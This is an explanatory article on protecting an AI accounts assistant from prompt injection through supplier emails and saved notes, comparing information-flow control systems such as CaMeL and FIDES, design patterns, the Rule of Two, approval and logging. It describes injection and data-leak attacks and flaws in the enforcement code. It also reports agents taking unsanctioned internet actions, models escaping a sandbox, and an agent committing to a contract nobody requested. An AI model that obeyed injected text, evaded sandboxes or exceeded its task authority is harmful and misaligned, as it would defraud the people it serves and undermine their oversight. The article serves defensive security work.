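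The account number could come from the supplier record, a saved note or the email itself. If the program that drafts payments accepts account numbers only from the supplier record, no wording in an email, summary or note can directly change where Hallam's money goes. For this danger, the rows for text, tokens, session state and saved memory become less urgent, and the team can concentrate on who can edit the supplier record. The amount is harder to protect because it has to come from the supplier's invoice, so the team would need to compare it with the original order.

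OWASP's findings fit this approach. Practitioners' views closely matched the incident data on sensitive information disclosure (what leaks out) and excessive agency (what an agent can do), but not on prompt injection, which is one cause of both. Invicti reports that OWASP's advice is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build a system in which nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

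MITRE (2026) traced attacks on OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed, by mapping them to the techniques in ATLAS. It identified chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on, so defenders can concentrate on blocking them. This suggests that tracing can shorten the list of techniques to block, but there is little evidence on whether companies that act on the shorter list lose less money.

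A company can test an entry in its threat model. MITRE (2026) developed scenarios for simulating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The finance team could give the assistant a dummy invoice with the wrong account number and check whether the payment program rejects it.

Tracing covers only the actions the team thought to include, and it goes out of date when the system changes. The finance team should repeat it whenever the assistant gains a tool, a source of data or a new kind of memory. For example, if the assistant starts sending its own replies to suppliers, every confidential record it can read could leave the company by email.

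## Which controls still work when an injection gets past the filter?

If the filter passes the impostor's email and the model treats it as genuine, the company depends on controls that work even when the model is wrong. David C recommends concentrating on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies fixed rules to what the system may do, rather than only trying to keep hostile text away from the model. He also says that when a model processes something from another party, its privileges should drop to that party's, a rule he takes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Hallam Paper can't draft payments from the company's account, so a model that has read Hallam's email shouldn't be able to either.

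A company that followed that rule strictly could not use the accounts assistant, whose job is to act on suppliers' emails. Companies and researchers have therefore looked for controls that keep most of the rule's protection and still let an agent do useful work.

### Permissions and identities

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The accounts assistant needs to read supplier mail, look up invoices and draft payments. It doesn't need to release payments, edit the supplier record or read the payroll. If its credentials don't allow an action, no injection can make it perform that action.

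Permissions can still be too broad for the task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes an invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription before it lapses so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract. An employee would have asked a manager, and conventional software would have stopped because no rule covered the case. OpenAI recommends tying an agent's authority to the task and requiring independent approval for any new commitment. The example involves no attacker, but an injected instruction could lead to the same payment.

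The assistant also needs its own identity. If it used the clerk's login, it would inherit the clerk's power to release payments, and the log would not show which of them had acted. OpenAI advises against giving agents long-lived or shared passwords and keys. Its own systems create a token for each task, tied to the agent and to the person who started the task. They then exchange the token for short-lived credentials that work only for a particular resource and action. The credentials stay out of the model's context, so an injection can't get the model to repeat them.

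### Limits on amounts, destinations and code

The program that drafts payments can enforce limits that the model cannot change. It might refuse any draft above £5,000, but it would also need a daily limit, or a misled assistant could draft ten payments of £4,999. It can restrict payments to accounts in the supplier record, and a similar check can restrict outgoing email to addresses on file. As EchoLeak showed, a list of approved destinations has to exclude any that forward data elsewhere.

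OpenAI suggests comparing such limits by an agent's "maximum completed effect", the worst outcome it can produce before something else makes an independent decision. The accounts assistant can't complete a payment, because the clerk has to release it, but it can complete a web request, and nobody can recall confidential data sent that way. The finance team therefore has to limit what the assistant can read and where it can send data, as well as what it can pay.

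Isolated execution, or sandboxing, does the same for code that an agent writes and runs. A sandbox can fail because it permits too much or because an agent gets around it, and *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) gives an example of each. The UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in a sandbox that allowed internet access, and in 10 runs the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In an OpenAI incident, models got around the isolation. Neither case involved prompt injection, but a company that relies on a sandbox should check both what it permits and whether agents can get around it.

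A company can test these limits without finding an injection that fools its model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests tool restrictions by assuming that the attacker already controls the model and inserting the attacker's tool calls directly. It ran 609 combinations of a task and an attack. The finance team could submit the impostor's payment directly to the payment program and see whether it is refused. Unlike a good score on an injection test, a pass would remain valid when the team changed models.

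### Information-flow control on the accounts assistant

Fixed limits can't cover every case, because the same action may be right when the clerk requests it and wrong when the request comes from an email. Information-flow control deals with this by tracking where data came from and using that record to decide what the agent may do. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to language-model agents. The adapted method has three steps.

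1. **Label the data.** Each item gets an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (the set of people who may read it). The software attaches the labels when a tool fetches the data. Hallam's email is untrusted, and its readers are the finance team and Hallam. The clerk's request and the supplier record are trusted.
2. **Carry the labels forward.** Anything derived from several items gets the most restrictive combination of their labels. If z comes from x and y, its label is ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), where ⊔ means "combine". A mixture of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and its readers are the people who could read both sources.
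3. **Check before acting.** Before a tool runs, a policy engine compares the labels with the rules for that tool. A typical rule allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and the details that matter, came from trusted data. Another allows the agent to send information only to people on its reader list.

The confidentiality labels also prevent accidental leaks. Suppose the assistant drafts a reply to Hallam after reading a rival supplier's contract. The email's permitted readers are {finance, Hallam} and the contract's are {finance, rival}, so only the finance team can read anything based on both. The software will block the reply, whether an injection or a mistake brought the contract into it.

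Under the integrity rule, everything the model writes after reading Hallam's email is untrusted, so the model can no longer draft a payment. The usual solution is the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never sees the email. The software stores the email in a named variable and shows the privileged model only the name. If the task requires reading the email, the privileged model passes the variable to a quarantined model that has no tools, and the software stores the answer in another variable.

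If the clerk asks the assistant to pay Hallam's latest invoice, the planner can decide on the steps up front: fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract the amount, look up the account in the supplier record, and draft the payment. An injection in the email might make the quarantined model return the wrong amount, but it can't add a step or change where the account number comes from. The policy has to accept an untrusted amount, so the payment program still needs to compare it with the original order.

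A request to deal with the morning's supplier mail is harder, because the right steps depend on what the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent when no single sequence of tool calls works for all possible content. Their system can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, or to choosing from a fixed list such as "invoice", "mailbox change" and "other". A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker only one bit of influence over the plan, but the attacker could still use it to get a fake invoice treated as an invoice.

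### How CaMeL and FIDES performed

Two systems from 2025 put these ideas into practice. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, has the privileged model write a short Python program for the whole task before any untrusted data arrives. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against the policies. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

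FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It hides data in variables only when reading that data would make the planner's context less trusted. The planner can open a variable, but it then loses access to tools that require trusted context.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A basic agent let through 152 injections. FIDES let through 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. These counts exclude cases that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks but the researchers judged unsuccessful after reading them. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when not under attack.

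| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, policies enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policies enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four kinds of work, weighted equally, fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Some of that loss was intentional, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. In other cases, GPT-4o mixed up variable names or opened a variable it didn't need. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

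CaMeL has done worse when other researchers tested it. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran it on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. *AgentSys* (2026) also reports no successful attacks and about 30% of tasks completed. On the banking tasks, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with its policies on and about twice as many with them off. All three teams were promoting rival designs, and their results depend on how well they set up CaMeL. But they agree that CaMeL stops the attacks and that its policies, as configured, also block a lot of legitimate work. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL also needed 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on a typical task.

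"Guarantee" means different things in these systems. Costa and colleagues proved that FIDES has a property called explicit secrecy, which means the agent can't copy secret data directly to a place where an outsider can see it. An outsider who can watch which tools the agent calls might still infer something about that data. The CaMeL paper offered no comparable proof and called formalising the system a "crucial direction" for further work.

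Garby and colleagues went further with a small programming language for agents. Its security properties have computer-checked proofs, which cover the interpreter that actually calls the model. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs and completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. They also noticed that in 97 of the 144 banking combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that the plan would never include. An agent that plans before it reads anything will normally resist these attacks without checking labels, so a near-perfect score on AgentDojo is weaker evidence for label checking than it appears.

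### Successors and early deployments

Companies increasingly connect several agents, and CaMeL's protection doesn't automatically extend to the group. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each running CaMeL. One queried a database, one sent notifications, and one coordinated the other two. The coordinator put a summary of the database's contents, including an instruction the researchers had planted there, into its written request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. An accounts assistant that passes supplier text to a records agent would have the same weakness.

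The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures are so close that the benchmark alone would hardly justify the change. The better reason for it is that an adversary who knew the system could repeat the attack the researchers constructed. Multi-CaMeL also made the agents less useful, though only modestly with the strongest models.

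Other papers extended CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds checks on the agent's plan before it runs, whereas CaMeL applies its policies only at each tool call. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a desktop. Running 17 tasks cost $5.40 in model fees, or $11.57 with an added consistency check.

Developers can also try information-flow control in ordinary products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar feature in GitHub's command-line coding agent, though the feature so far covers only some tools. Both are experimental. If a developer forgets to label a tool, Agent Framework treats data from that tool as trusted and public, and Microsoft has asked users whether it should reverse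 that default. For a finance department it clearly should, because one forgotten label on the mail tool would make the software trust the impostor's email as much as the supplier record.

### Design patterns for narrower agents

A company can get much of this protection by designing an agent for a narrower job. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The table applies the patterns to the accounts assistant.

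| Pattern | How the accounts assistant could use it | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Turn each clerk's request into one of a few fixed actions, and never show the model the results | Nothing by email, because the model never reads one |
| Plan-then-execute | Fix the list of tool calls before reading any mail | Change the details that go into those calls |
| Map-reduce | Have a separate model examine each attachment and report only whether it is an invoice | Pass off another file as an invoice |
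| Dual LLM | Let the planner handle emails only as variables | Make the quarantined model return a false value |
| Code-then-execute | Write a program for the task before reading any mail, as CaMeL does | Make the program process false values |
| Context minimisation | Delete the user's request from the context before the model writes its answer | Influence whatever the model did before the deletion |

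The main objection to these patterns is how much they rule out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't solve arbitrary tasks, and they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. A company that bought an assistant to handle whatever arrives in the inbox may not accept an action selector. Garby and colleagues object more narrowly that building the dual LLM split into a system's architecture makes the system rigid. They prefer to let each program decide what to isolate and have the label checks enforce safety.

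The patterns also protect an agent's choice of actions better than the content of those actions. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, an assistant plans to email today's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in a calendar entry can change what the email says but not who receives it.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a manager can apply without knowing how an agent works. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

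The accounts assistant has all three. The finance team could drop the first by accepting mail only from trustworthy senders, but a criminal might control a supplier's mailbox. Removing the company's records or the ability to draft payments would leave the assistant with little to do. That leaves supervision. The team already supervises payments, because the clerk releases them, but it doesn't supervise changes to the assistant's memory. Nobody approved the change when the assistant saved a note about Hallam's new account.

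The rule also has a gap when an agent keeps notes between sessions, because Meta counts the properties within one session and starts over with each fresh context. A note from an earlier session can carry an attacker's claim into a later one that appears to satisfy the rule because it reads no outside material. The team would have to count any note that came from an email as untrustworthy input.

Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, calls the rule a good starting point but not enough, objecting that requiring approval shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Meta largely agrees. It warns that a user may confirm a prompt blindly and that the rule doesn't cover agents' ordinary mistakes or false statements in their answers. It also says the rule supplements least privilege but doesn't replace it.

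### What the guarantees leave out

Suppose a criminal who controls Hallam's mailbox sends a copy of a genuine invoice with only the bank account number changed. The invoice contains no instruction, and the clerk has asked the assistant to pay it. If the assistant takes the account number from the invoice, it will pay the criminal without departing from its plan.

Both of the successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent were of this kind. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's plan had marked the file as trusted, which the system allows because some legitimate tasks require it. When the researchers removed the option to mark files as trusted, the attack failed, but so did some legitimate tasks that depend on a file. CaMeL failed on the same payment task in its developers' tests, and they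 classified the attack as one that CaMeL does not defend against.

Labels can still show that nobody has verified the account number. The software can then refuse to use it, or hold the payment until the clerk has confirmed the number by phone. But a false account number would get the same label as a true one, because both arrive in an untrusted email.

A guarantee also covers only the policy as written. According to Microsoft, GitHub's server labels everything in a private repository as trusted. If an employee pasted a customer's message into a private repository, the server would label that message as trusted even though an outsider wrote it.

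An agent can also obey its policy and still make a bad decision. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, without reading the transaction's description, and changed the password. The agent broke no rule because the amount was trusted data, and the benchmark counted the result as a success. On a real account, the password change might have locked out the owner for no good reason.

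The code that enforces the rules can have flaws too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates labels only along the branch of a program that runs, so a secret can leak through the branch that doesn't. CaMeL also retries failed programs without tracking the retries, so repeated attempts could reveal a secret one bit at a time. Exploiting either flaw would take much more skill than writing a false invoice.

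### What human approval can and cannot do

Most of these systems ask a person to decide when the rules can't. People who approve many requests may stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Microsoft writes that constant approval "erodes vigilance", Costa and colleagues mention confirmation fatigue, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worry that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions. The concern is reasonable, but none of the three measures it for AI agents. Motwani assumed the share of bad requests that the user approved in an experiment with invoice payments, so a company can't look up how many fraudulent payments its clerk would miss.

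*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier studies made protected agents finish without human help, but scored unprotected ones as if a person were there to approve every action. Because many agents do ask for approval in practice, the researchers counted how many approvals each design would need. Even basic information-flow control reduced that number by a factor of up to 1.5 on AgentDojo without lowering task completion. Their own agent, Prudentia, which knows the policies and plans around them, needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than existing designs. When nobody was available to approve actions, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES.

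Part of the saving comes from the agent asking the clerk once whether to trust an email, rather than asking for approval of each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the clerk answers one question instead of ten, but wrongly trusting the email authorises all ten actions. For supplier mail, it would be safer to let the clerk vouch for an email's routine contents and still require separate approval for anything that affects a payment.

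The clerk also needs the right information. If the approval prompt shows only "Approve payment to Hallam Paper, £1,840?", the clerk will approve the impostor's payment, because the name and amount are correct. The prompt should also show the account number, whether it matches the supplier record, where it came from and whether anyone has verified it. Ordinary code should produce this text, because an injection could make the model write that it had already checked the account.

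Current products fall short of this. In Agent Framework, the prompt names the tool and the label that caused the block, and Microsoft says it wants better ways to explain why the user has to decide. One of Microsoft's sample policies shows a warning when a message would reveal information to new people, but it identifies them by user ID, which few employees would recognise.

Approval should also apply to one exact action. *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do* (Stevens, 2026) recommends binding each approval and keeping a decision record for every request. For a payment, the software could bind the clerk's approval to the payee, account and amount, so that changing any of them would cancel the approval. Otherwise, a misled assistant could obtain approval for one payment and submit another.

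### Logs that help a company recover

When Hallam complains three weeks later that nobody has paid its invoice, the finance team will have to trace the payment record back to the draft, then to the account number, the saved note, and finally the impostor's email. The team then has to find everything else the email influenced, which it can do only if the software recorded each value's source.

David C suggests logging the model's full input and output where possible, along with its tool use and other requests to outside systems. He adds that an attacker will probably need several attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. OpenAI recommends keeping evidence that links the person who started a task to the agent, the action and its effect, so that an investigator can tell on whose authority the agent acted. Agent Framework records the labels and the policy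 decision for each call, and these records would also show whether a rule allowed the payment or a person overrode a rule.

Companies need to keep logs for longer than an injection can stay dormant. A poisoned note about a supplier that invoices quarterly could do nothing for three months, so a company that deletes its logs after 30 days would lose its record of the email that planted it before the theft happened. The assistant's identity should not have permission to edit or delete the logs. The logs will also contain confidential invoices and contracts, so they need the same protection as any other copy of those records.

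Recovery also depends on preparation. OpenAI advises that suspending an agent should stop it from getting new credentials, end its current tasks and sessions, and notify the systems it uses. The company using the agent should then check that earlier credentials no longer work. The finance team would also need an earlier copy of the supplier record and a contact at its bank. A short delay before new payees receive money would give the team time to stop a payment, which is much easier than recovering the money afterward.

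### Better models or hard limits?

Some people expect models to eventually resist injection well enough to make the remaining risk tolerable, while others want hard limits whatever the models can do. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a comment on Meta's rule from the security blog mbgsec, welcomed the growing popularity of hard boundaries and complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still said injection could be fixed. That may be true of individuals, but OpenAI's 2026 guide calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and says that controls must keep working when an agent is mistaken or manipulated.

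The best evidence for relying on models is how fast they have improved. GPT-6 Astra followed only 0.21% of indirect injections in OpenAI's tests, without the large loss of usefulness that CaMeL and FIDES cause. Simpler defences can also do well. In a benchmark in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, a model that cleans tool results was about as secure as CaMeL or more secure, and it used about half the input tokens of an unprotected agent. A company whose assistant only summarises mail could reasonably decide that a good model is enough.

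A low failure rate is less comforting for payments. If Astra's rate applied to emails that try to divert a £40,000 payment, each email would be worth £84 on average to the criminal and cost almost nothing to send. The rate might not hold against adaptive attackers, who defeated most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare this to computer vision, where researchers have spent over a decade trying to stop small changes to an image from fooling a model and still haven't solved the problem.

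Hard limits also protect against failures other than injection. The agents in the UK AI Security Institute's challenge misused their internet access even though no outsider had planted an instruction. A model that resisted every injection could still do the same. Microsoft suggests assuming that a model's mistake or an attacker could cause anything an agent can do for its user. On that assumption, better resistance to injection makes a bad outcome less likely, but only permissions and fixed checks limit how bad it can be.

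The two positions differ less than they seem to, because better models remain more useful under hard limits. FIDES completed more tasks with o1 than with GPT-4o, and multi-CaMeL reduced the performance of the strongest models the least. How much a limit gets in the way also depends on the action. If the finance team takes account numbers only from the supplier record, it has to make one phone call when a supplier changes banks, so it should do this however good its model is. Forbidding the assistant to act on anything it reads in an email would remove most of its value to the team, and for a change of mailbox, a model that resists injection and a good log may be enough.
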